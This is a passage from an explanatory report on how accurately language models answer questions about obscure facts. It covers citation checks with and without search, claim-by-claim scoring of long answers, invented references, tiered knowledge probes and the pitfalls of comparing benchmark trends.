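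This standard is stricter than truth, because a true claim still fails if the cited page doesn't support it. A hallucination rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The rates also can't be compared with those from SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

The software also makes mistakes. On the claims that the two students checked, it agreed with them 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions. The software is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but the check covered only ten answers, all about research.

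### What search changed on HalluHard

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. The table shows their hallucination rates, in percent:

| Field | GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
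| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, but in the detailed results only Opus 4.5 has that rate.

Search helped overall. It halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Adding search to GPT-5.2 lowered the average by almost 16 points, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, with thinking but no search for either model, lowered it by 11.

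With search, the rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Neither increase is good evidence that search did harm, because with samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce differences of about three points in law and five in programming. GPT-5.2's rate on law without search also ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% across its three thinking settings, with no steady trend.

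Search may have had less to add in law. Many of the legal questions test standard rules, such as when a court will admit a witness's testimony, and models made fewer unsupported claims on them even without search. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern for popular subjects on PopQA.

### Finding a source and reading it

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source for something it didn't support:

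| Model | Search | Wrong or invented reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | No | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 nearly always cited a real source, and most of their remaining errors were claims that the source did not support. Among claims with a correct reference, 49% of GPT-5.2's and 24% of Opus 4.5's were unsupported, down from 66% and 74% without search.

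In one example the paper gives of this kind of error, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the test requires answers that don't change. A reader who only checked that the cited paper existed would have missed the mistake.

The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. This probably explains part of Claude's lead, because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages. Being unable to open PDFs would especially reduce accuracy on rare facts, since a detail from a paper's methods section may appear only in the full text, while the paper's title appears in many places on the web.

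Depending on the model, 3–20% of the wrong references in the first of three answers appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three answers in the fields that require citations but fell in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

HalluHard is only partly a test of rare facts. A question based on a little-cited paper can still be about something well known. One research question, for example, is how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, which any textbook on the subject explains. Often the hard part is supporting a detailed answer with exact sources. Both models are also from 2025, and their successors may read sources better.

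### Whether closed-book accuracy still matters

Closed-book tests might seem out of date if most people use products that can search. On SimpleQA, search nearly eliminates the errors that these tests measure. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 had a lower average hallucination rate than Opus 4.5 without search, but a higher one with it. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that the better model without search isn't always the better one with it. Someone choosing a product for looking up obscure people should therefore give more weight to tests with search turned on.

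The argument for closed-book tests is strongest for long answers. A user who asks for one birth year needs one search, while a biography with 40 claims could need dozens. In HalluHard, the grading software's searches for roughly 120 claims cost about $0.11, or a tenth of a cent per claim, and most of the grading cost came from running the language model. Reading the search results takes more resources than searching. At 1,500 words of evidence per claim, the model would have to read 60,000 words to check the whole biography while the user waited. A product will probably look up some of the claims and leave the rest to the model's memory.

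Some models have no search. Fan and colleagues couldn't test the open models with search because the services that run them didn't offer it. A developer can add a search tool to such a model, but without one it answers only from memory. A model running on a phone without an internet connection also has only its memory to draw on.

Closed-book accuracy is a poor measure of how well a product with web search answers short questions, but it is still useful for estimating errors in what the product doesn't look up. Its importance should decline as search and reading get cheaper, because products will be able to check more of each answer. It will decline more slowly for obscure subjects, where a model with no knowledge of the subject may fail to find the right page or reject a wrong one.

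## Long answers about little-known people and places

A request for the birth year of Maria Santos, the invented sculptor, produces one answer, while a request for a paragraph about her produces perhaps 30 claims, all chosen by the model. A model with patchy knowledge could in principle write a short paragraph without errors, but it would have to assess whether each claim was reliable enough to include. A model can be good at declining single questions and still be bad at deciding which claims to leave out.

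Long answers have probably become more accurate since 2023, but they are still much less accurate on obscure subjects than on famous ones. It's less clear whether this gap has narrowed, because researchers have kept changing the tests.

### Scoring one claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the scoring method that most later studies adapt:

1. The model receives a prompt such as "Tell me a bio of Ylona Garcia."
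2. A language model splits the text into short claims with one piece of information each, and people correct the split.
3. Fact-checkers compare each claim with English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by all claims, averaged over the people the model agreed to write about.

One sentence about Garcia, an entertainer, listed three television shows. It contained eight claims, paraphrased here:

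| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programs | Supported |
| One of them was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television program | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television program | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
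| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television program | Irrelevant |

The sentence scores 4 out of 8, or 50%. The irrelevant claims count against it because they only expand on unsupported ones.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about rare people and found that three were true. The method therefore slightly underestimates the accuracy of answers about people with thin Wikipedia articles.

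Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so later studies mostly use software to find relevant passages and a language model to judge each claim.

### Raising the score by saying less

If the sentence about Garcia had stopped after *ASAP*, it would have scored 100%. The shorter answer would have been better, but a model can also score well by leaving out facts it could have stated correctly. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate next to the score.

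A recall-adjusted score instead builds the amount of information into the formula. One common form sets a target of K supported claims:

- Precision = supported claims / all claims
- Recall = supported claims / K, with a maximum of 1
- Adjusted score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

(This "recall" means how much an answer covers, not how well a model retrieves a stored fact.) Here are three invented answers about the same person, with K = 20:

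| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 | 18 | 60% | 90% | 72% |
| Selective | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Very short | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The very short answer has the best precision but the worst adjusted score. With K = 5 it would rank first, so the ranking depends on how much detail the tester thinks users want.

A fixed target also unfairly penalizes answers about obscure subjects. If only six facts about a village are documented, an answer that gives all six correctly has a recall of 30% and an adjusted score of 46%. A fair test would need a lower target for the village than for Paris.

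Counts of correct claims can show whether a model improved by saying less. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5 with thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of claims by o3. GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3. These averages imply that wrong claims fell from about 1.1 to 0.3 per response while correct claims fell by only 6%, so GPT-5 improved mostly by avoiding errors rather than by saying less.

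### Results by rarity in 2023 and 2024

Min and colleagues tested language models on 183 people from Wikipedia, grouped into five bands of rarity by their page views or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever was larger. People in the rarest band had fewer than 100 views or mentions, and those in the most frequent band had at least 100,000. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, with 80% for the most frequent band and 16% for the rarest.

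PerplexityAI, a product that searches the web, scored 72% overall, but it still scored half as high on little-known people as on well-known ones. Earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on rarity.

Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate. Biographies usually begin with nationality and profession, which many texts repeat, and move on to details that few texts mention. An early mistake can also lead to later ones. A test with one short question per person would miss both problems.

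GPT-4 had about the same precision as ChatGPT but made 61 claims per biography instead of 37, so it gave users considerably more correct information.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 7,900 names taken from real conversations with chatbots, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. Software checked the answers of 15 models against web pages found through Google. All eight models compared on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page were less accurate on those without one, including two models that could search the web. The researchers dropped names for which they found no usable web pages, so even this test leaves out the most obscure subjects.

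Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, 93.4%, but it answered for only 73% of the names. GPT-4o scored 92.3% and answered for 95%. Haiku led because it declined the harder names. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Haiku scored 93.7%.

These percentages make the models look more accurate than they are, because many claims are trivial, such as the claim that the University of Cambridge is a university. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a strict score, which gives credit only if every claim in an answer is supported. On the shared names, GPT-4o got 39.7% and GPT-3.5 got 39.0%, so the newer model was hardly better. In a manual check of three models, 19–27% of the claims the software had marked as unsupported were not real mistakes.

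### OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI has since run newer models on prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of machine-written questions that ask for detailed answers about objects or concepts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives these shares of false claims:

| Model | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
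| GPT-5 with thinking | 1.4% | 3.7% |

GPT-5 was far more accurate than o3. Compared with GPT-4o, however, it was only slightly more accurate on biographies and slightly less accurate on objects. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 alone would therefore exaggerate the progress.

These figures can't extend the 2023 series. OpenAI used o3 to extract claims and check them against the web, while Min and colleagues used people and Wikipedia. OpenAI also says the biographies are about notable individuals, and it doesn't break down the results by rarity.

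### Rivers, disasters and cars

In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) again grouped entities by rarity, using a much larger set called RiDiC, which has 1,000 each of rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided each type into a head, torso and tail, as in Head-to-Tail, using English Wikipedia page views from 2024. The Yangtze is in the head, Michigan's Grand River in the torso and England's River Yare in the tail.

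They asked GPT-5 and two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to write about each subject in English. They repeated this in Chinese for subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page. The table gives the percentage of claims that the subject's own Wikipedia page supported:

| Subject | Model | English head | Torso | Tail | Chinese head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 74 | 63 | 50 | 50 | 39 | 35 |
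| Rivers | Llama | 58 | 42 | 25 | 39 | 26 | 15 |
| Rivers | Qwen | 61 | 45 | 27 | 43 | 31 | 18 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 88 | 85 | 63 | 45 | 47 | 39 |
| Disasters | Llama | 72 | 70 | 43 | 48 | 41 | 27 |
| Disasters | Qwen | 74 | 70 | 42 | 45 | 42 | 27 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 77 | 72 | 63 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Cars | Llama | 53 | 48 | 32 | 33 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | Qwen | 58 | 49 | 35 | 40 | 29 | 23 |

In English, every model did worse on the torso than on the head, and worst on the tail. GPT-5 did better than the small models in every English band, and its lead was usually largest on the tail.

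GPT-5 made almost as many claims about obscure subjects as about famous ones. It made about 30 claims about each famous river and 27 about each obscure one, and the numbers for disasters and cars hardly changed. Multiplying claims by precision gives roughly 22 supported claims for a famous river and 14 for an obscure one, compared with about 19 and 7 for Llama. GPT-5's higher precision therefore didn't come from making fewer claims.

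Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 was more likely than Qwen to leave out individual facts it had low confidence in. Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the models' answers with those in Wikidata. For tail rivers, they could compare 420 lengths from GPT-5 and 507 from Qwen. For head rivers, the numbers were almost equal, at 76 and 78. GPT-5's lengths for tail rivers were off by 17% on average, compared with 80% for Qwen.

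Scores for Chinese are much lower, partly because of how the answers are checked. When the researchers translated the FActScore data into Chinese, the software's score was 7.8 points below the human checkers' score.

### What more evidence changed

A claim about a little-known river can be true and still be missing from a short Wikipedia article. Braslavski and colleagues therefore repeated the check with pages from a Wikipedia search and, for tail subjects, with pages that link to the subject's article. Only the checking software used this evidence, so the test remained closed-book.

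On tail subjects in English, the search results raised Llama's and Qwen's scores by one to five points. GPT-5's score rose from 50% to 53% for rivers but fell from 63% to 62% for disasters and from 63% to 59% for cars. Adding linked pages instead of the search results gave similar or lower scores.

The software checks each claim against only five passages, so in some cases the extra pages probably crowded out the right passage and caused a supported claim to be marked unsupported. This lowered scores more for head subjects, whose own articles already covered most claims. GPT-5's scores on head subjects fell by 8 to 12 points.

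The measured gap between well-known and little-known subjects depends heavily on the evidence the checking software uses. When the software used only the subject's page, GPT-5's gap was 24 points for rivers, 25 for disasters and 14 for cars. When it also used search results, the gaps for the same answers were 13, 14 and 8 points. A change in the checking software could therefore easily be mistaken for progress on little-known subjects.

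RiDiC also leaves out the rarest subjects. Wikidata lists more than 426,000 rivers, but fewer than 18,000 had an English article that editors hadn't marked as incomplete, and the researchers sampled only from those.

### Invented references

A model asked for scholarly references also chooses its own claims, and each reference combines several rare facts, such as a title, authors and a year. Smith and colleagues fitted their formula for size and frequency to such lists. Other researchers have compared model versions by counting references to works that don't exist. HalluHard also checks whether a source supports the claim.

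In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had two models write short papers on 42 topics (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-4 also gave more real references, 340 compared with 101.

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with similar prompts in June 2025 and found that 20% of its 176 references were invented. The rate was 6% for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have received less research. The overall rate is close to GPT-4's from two years earlier, but the topics were different and the model wrote only six reviews.

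Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same prompts in four fields and looked up their references in three catalogs. A strict match required nearly correct details. Most references that failed it were close to a real work, so the looser match is a better guide to outright invention:

| Model | References given | Failed strict match | Failed looser match | Real by looser match |
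|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45% | 17% | 6,519 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11% | 9% | 3,224 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 49% | 19% | 6,255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 57% | 23% | 5,275 |

GPT-5 mini had a much lower failure rate than GPT-4o mini, but it gave only half as many real references. These were also better known, with a median of 1,036 citations compared with 743 for GPT-4o mini. Much of its improvement therefore came from giving fewer and safer references.

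Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than its predecessor when listing references, which may be partly because it tried more obscure works. Its confirmed references had a median of 362 citations, half of its predecessor's. It was cautious on the short questions of SimpleQA Verified, but not when it listed references.

When a model can't give a shorter list, the results can be much worse. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. The share they couldn't match to a real title ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for a small Tencent model. It was 51% for GPT-5 and 22% for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 4 Maverick's failure rate was 46% in this study but 12% or 34% in Naser's, depending on how references were matched, so rates from different studies can't form a single trend.

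Medical studies from 2026 vary just as much. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 invented 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopedic guidelines. That is close to the 7.9% that an earlier study, using different prompts, found for GPT-4o mini. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that 28% of 300 references on neurological intensive care from GPT-5.3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 didn't exist.

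### Has the gap narrowed?

On FActScore in 2023, ChatGPT scored 64 points lower for the rarest people than for those most often viewed or mentioned. GPT-5 scored at most 25 points lower for the rarest subjects in RiDiC than for the most popular ones. Most of the difference between these two gaps could come from the tests, because RiDiC's rarest group includes well-documented subjects such as the 1977 earthquake in Vrancea, Romania, while the rarest people in FActScore had fewer than 100 page views or mentions.

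Comparing models within RiDiC avoids this problem. Llama 3 8B's gaps were 33 points for rivers, 29 for disasters and 21 for cars, all larger than GPT-5's. But GPT-5 is almost certainly a much larger model, so its smaller gaps may be due to its size rather than to newer training methods.

Measured in errors, the relative gap between obscure and famous subjects was wider for GPT-5 than for Llama. GPT-5's share of unsupported claims was 1.6 to 3.1 times as high for obscure subjects as for famous ones, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 times for Llama. GPT-5 made fewer unsupported claims than Llama about both, but the reduction was proportionally larger for famous subjects.

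Accuracy on obscure subjects has therefore probably risen, and the gap in points may have shrunk, though the evidence for that is weak. Braslavski and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone with access to several generations of one model family could test them on the same 3,000 subjects with the same checking software.

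## Whether rare facts lag behind headline benchmarks

Models are improving more slowly on rare facts than on headline benchmarks, but the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. GPT-4 answered 67% of one set of obscure questions correctly in 2023, and OpenAI's models took about three more years to reach the same score on the next harder set. On the hardest set, the leading models of 2026 still score close to what a tiny model can get by guessing. Meanwhile, the best score on a test of research-level mathematics rose to 94%.

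### Three ways to measure a lag

As GPT-5's results on rivers, disasters and cars showed, a gap can be smaller in percentage points and larger by another measure. There are at least three reasonable ways to compare trends over time:

- Percentage points gained per year.
- Change in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. It is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 3 at 95%.
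- Delay, meaning the number of years until rare facts reach a score that common facts reached earlier.

Suppose the log-odds for common and rare facts both rise by 1 a year, with rare facts three years behind. The two scores then follow identical S-shaped curves, one of them shifted:

| Year | Common facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 61 |
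| 2 | 88% | 27% | 61 |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

In the first year, common facts gain 23 percentage points and rare facts gain 7, so rare facts seem to be falling behind. Between years 3 and 4, common facts gain 3 points and rare facts gain 23, so rare facts seem to be catching up quickly. In log-odds, the two improve at the same rate throughout and rare facts stay three years behind, so the apparent change comes from measuring the gap in percentage points.

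Log-odds are usually the fairest of the three for comparing rates, but they become unreliable near 0% and 100%. On a 200-question test, going from 99% to 99.5% takes one more right answer, yet it adds as much to the log-odds as going from 50% to 67%. Delay is the easiest to interpret, but it makes sense only if a given score means much the same thing on both sets of questions.

### Scores from common to obscure facts

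Li's closed-book probes are well suited to this comparison because they sort questions into seven tiers, from the capital of Norway to the course of a minor Russian river. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right. The last column shows the average gain, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in size among 93 open models.

| Tier | Sample question | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain per tenfold size |
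|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 81 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 7 |
| 2 | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 48 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 14 |
| 3 | When did Hunan Normal University open? | 9 | 51 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 28 |
| 4 | When did Lawrence Heritage State Park open? | 1 | 26 | 89 | 94 | 96 | 30 |
| 5 | When did people found the town of Eliot, Maine? | 1 | 3 | 64 | 91 | 95 | 22 |
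| 6 | When did the Museu da Misericórdia open? | 1 | 1 | 23 | 60 | 67 | 8 |
| 7 | Where does the Bolshaya Khopa flow? | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The first two tiers have been saturated for years, even for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The third is saturated for large models, and the fourth and fifth are nearly saturated for the leading ones. Only the sixth tier still separates the leading models clearly. The last column follows the S-shape in the example because extra size helps most in the middle tiers, where typical models score well below the ceiling and well above the floor.

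The tiers correspond only roughly to rarity. For example, the date of the Battle of Hastings is in the third tier, even though many texts mention it.

The seventh tier hardly measures knowledge. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, scored 18% on it, almost as high as GPT-5.5. Half of the questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one supporting detail, and a correct field without the detail earns half a point. A small model that always names a common field probably collects many of these half points. Li also acknowledges that lucky guesses contribute to scores in this tier and that nine of its questions are too easy. GPT-5.5 may know more of these facts than SmolLM2 does, but we can't tell from these scores.

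### Three years of OpenAI models

OpenAI's models provide the longest series of results on the same questions. None of them was a reference model for the tiers. GPT-5 wrote many of the easier questions but none in the top three tiers.

| Model | Released | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 82 | 67 | 26 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 80 | 56 | 25 | 9 |
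| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 92 | 82 | 47 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 92 | 80 | 44 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 87 | 60 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose 14 points in tier 4, 28 in tier 5, 41 in tier 6 and 11 in tier 7, so in points it rose fastest on the quite rare facts of tier 6. In log-odds, the gains were 1.7, 2.2, 1.8 and 0.9, so accuracy improved at similar rates in tiers 4 to 6 and clearly fell behind only in tier 7, which has the rarest facts.

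Accuracy on each tier lags years behind accuracy on the one before. GPT-4 scored 82% on tier 4, and OpenAI's models first reached that score on tier 5 about two years later, with GPT-4.1. GPT-4 scored 67% on tier 5, and OpenAI's models took about three years to reach that on tier 6, with GPT-5.5. GPT-4 scored 26% on tier 6, and after the same three years no OpenAI model in the results had reached that on tier 7. The lag seems to grow with rarity, though the guessing in tier 7 makes the last comparison weak.

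GPT-5.2 scored lower on tier 6 than GPT-4, so a study ending in December 2025 would have found no progress on these facts in nearly three years. Li suggests that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 were of similar size and that GPT-5.5 was much larger, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes.

### Headline tests over the same period

Tests of academic knowledge saturated early. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They released it in early 2025, and the first scores were very low. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, scored 48.4%. By mid-2026, Li listed the exam among tests on which leading models were approaching the ceiling.

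Progress in mathematics was even faster. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that if existing trends continued, models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores the forecast, reports that they reached 94% by September.

Todd was extending an upward trend, so the FrontierMath score in March 2025 was presumably below 32%. The rise to 94% over 18 months was therefore a gain of at least 3.5 in log-odds, or about 2.3 a year. On tier 6 of the probes, scores gained about 0.8 in a year from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5. On AA-Omniscience, the best score rose from 39% to 67% in under a year, a gain of about 1.2. By this measure, progress on FrontierMath was roughly three times as fast as on tier 6 and twice as fast as on AA-Omniscience.

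These ratios are rough. The dates don't match exactly, because the probe results include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Rates of change in log-odds also depend on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. A small improvement in ability can correct more answers when the questions are about equally hard than when their difficulty varies widely. Delay is even less useful here, because a score of 67% on founding years isn't comparable to 67% on mathematics problems.

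Li compared open models at a fixed size and found that reasoning scores rose quickly while scores on rare facts barely changed. This supports the same conclusion without relying on FrontierMath.

### What distorts the comparison

The way testers choose questions can by itself create a trend in scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026). As with SimpleQA, this lowered the first scores and makes later progress look faster than it was.

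Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to sort questions between tiers 6 and 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% on tier 6, up from 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11% on tier 7, down from 22%. The sorting produced much of both changes, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the size estimates.

Removing questions from a test once models can answer them lowers later scores and makes progress look slower, as with version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. But replacing a whole test with a harder one makes headline progress look faster. Scores on a new test typically start low, and the test attracts attention while they climb, but people stop citing it once they level off. The headline tests in any given year are therefore mostly ones whose scores are rising quickly, while scores on a fixed set of rare facts also go through periods of slow growth when they are very low or very high.

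Leaked questions raise later scores and make progress look faster than it is. A model trained on leaked questions from a test of rare facts can learn those facts without learning the millions of others that the test is meant to represent. Li's paper states that the probe questions should remain private but also announces the release of the full set, so scores for future models will need to be interpreted more cautiously. Li's software can generate new questions about different subjects in a few hours, and testing models on these would be a good way to check for leaks.

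Errors in the answer key make progress look smaller, because some correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model never matches them. If its true accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, its measured score rises from 47.5% to about 90%, and the measured gain in log-odds is 2.3 instead of 2.9.

Such errors are especially common for obscure subjects. Li took candidate questions on various obscure facts from Wikidata and checked them against other web sources. Between a third and almost half failed. Only a quarter of company headquarters were correct, often because a company had moved. For some sculptures, the database listed the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the artist. After Li corrected the answers to five questions in the hardest tier, all five dropped to tier 5, because models had already been giving the right answers. Any errors left in the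 answer key would make rare facts appear to lag more than they do.

A newer model can do better on rare facts without any improvement in how it learns, because its training cut-off, the date when its training text ends, is later. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify Hackergame, a Chinese university's annual hacking contest, but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly named 19 challenges from the 2023 contest. Li presents this as an example of a fact gradually entering models' parameters, but it may be partly because more text about the 2023 contest existed by the time Anthropic collected its training data. SimpleQA reduces this problem by setting a 2023 limit on its answers, although text about older facts keeps accumulating too.

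Scores on tier 5 fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 59% for Opus 4.7 and 41% for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop mainly to the later versions declining to answer far more often.

Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct for them. Selection, replacement and leaks mostly exaggerate progress on headline tests, while wrong reference answers and refusals mostly hide progress on rare facts, so the true lag is probably somewhat smaller than the raw scores suggest. But a gap as large as the one with FrontierMath is unlikely to disappear.

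### Other languages and local facts

Almost all of these scores come from questions in English. The probes include questions about an Indonesian college and a Brazilian museum, but an English question about an Indonesian college doesn't test how well a model answers in Indonesian or handles the questions Indonesians would ask.

Coverage in English appears to matter a great deal, even for subjects from outside the English-speaking world. Across 78 subjects in the probes, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between how often models answered correctly and the page views of the subject's English Wikipedia article. After accounting for page views, the number of other language editions with an article did not help predict accuracy. Models could therefore do poorly on a temple that has long articles in ten Asian languages but few English readers, at least when the question is in English.

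A person's name also affects whether models recognize them. Among computer scientists with similar citation counts, models recognized 23% of those with common East Asian names and 45% of those with distinctive names. Different Chinese names often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a model may have trouble telling which texts are about which person. Li removed the most ambiguous names, so the difference could be larger in ordinary use.

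Models also got the founding years of towns and other places right 31 percentage points less often than the places' prominence, measured by the number of Wikipedia editions covering them, would predict. For the founding years of academic journals, they did 20 points better than predicted. Li suggests that few texts about a town mention its founding date, as with the opening years of famous bridges.

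Models can still do worse on rare subjects when they are given the facts. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models facts from Wikidata and asked them to express them in sentences in English, Italian or Spanish. The rare subjects had few database entries and a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages. The models' sentences about these subjects were generally further in meaning from human-checked versions than their sentences about well-known subjects, and the size of the gap varied by model and language. The models also assigned lower probabilities to text about rare subjects, but that is weak evidence of a problem, since an unfamiliar name is harder to predict even for a model that uses it correctly.

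It is much less certain whether the language gap is closing, because comparable scores for successive models in other languages are scarce. In the test of rivers, disasters and cars, GPT-5 (2025) outscored Llama 3 8B (2024) on obscure subjects by 20 to 31 points in English but only 12 to 22 points in Chinese. In log-odds, its lead on rivers was about 1.1 in both languages, while its leads on disasters and cars were still smaller in Chinese. This is only slight evidence that progress has been slower in Chinese, because GPT-5 is almost certainly far larger than Llama 3 8B and the checking software was less accurate in Chinese. A good test would put the same local questions, written by local people, to several generations of one model family.

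### How reliable models are on common facts

The lag between rare and common facts matters less if models are also unreliable on common ones. Leading models score 99% or 100% on the first two tiers of the probes, but they answer each question only once, so a model could pass and still give a different answer the next day or if the question were worded differently.

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary prompts, grouped into 136 families of four related tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants every time over repeated attempts. The five best models solved 96–98% of prompts on a single attempt but passed only 86% of families on average.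 GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

Such a drop is unsurprising, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets all four of four independent answers right only 89% of the time. Scores are also lower because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

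However, the exam is poor evidence about common facts. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that more than half of the prompts include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Counting mugs and naming the capital of Norway are both easy for people, but they require quite different abilities from a model.

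WikiProfile is more relevant because a model had to answer all four questions about a fact correctly. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro did so for about 95% of facts from the most-viewed pages and 79% of facts from the least-viewed. So it was not completely reliable even on well-documented facts when the wording varied, but it failed four to five times as often on obscure ones.

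## Which trends can be extrapolated

Few trends in accuracy on rare facts can be extrapolated far. The link between model size and the number of facts stored is the steadiest, but changes in training can shift it, and outsiders don't know how large the next models will be. Forecasts also have a poor record. In 2022, researchers calculated that answering questions about rare facts well would take a model millions of times larger than any they had tested. In 2023, two prominent executives expected hallucination to be mostly gone by 2025.

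### The 2022 projection

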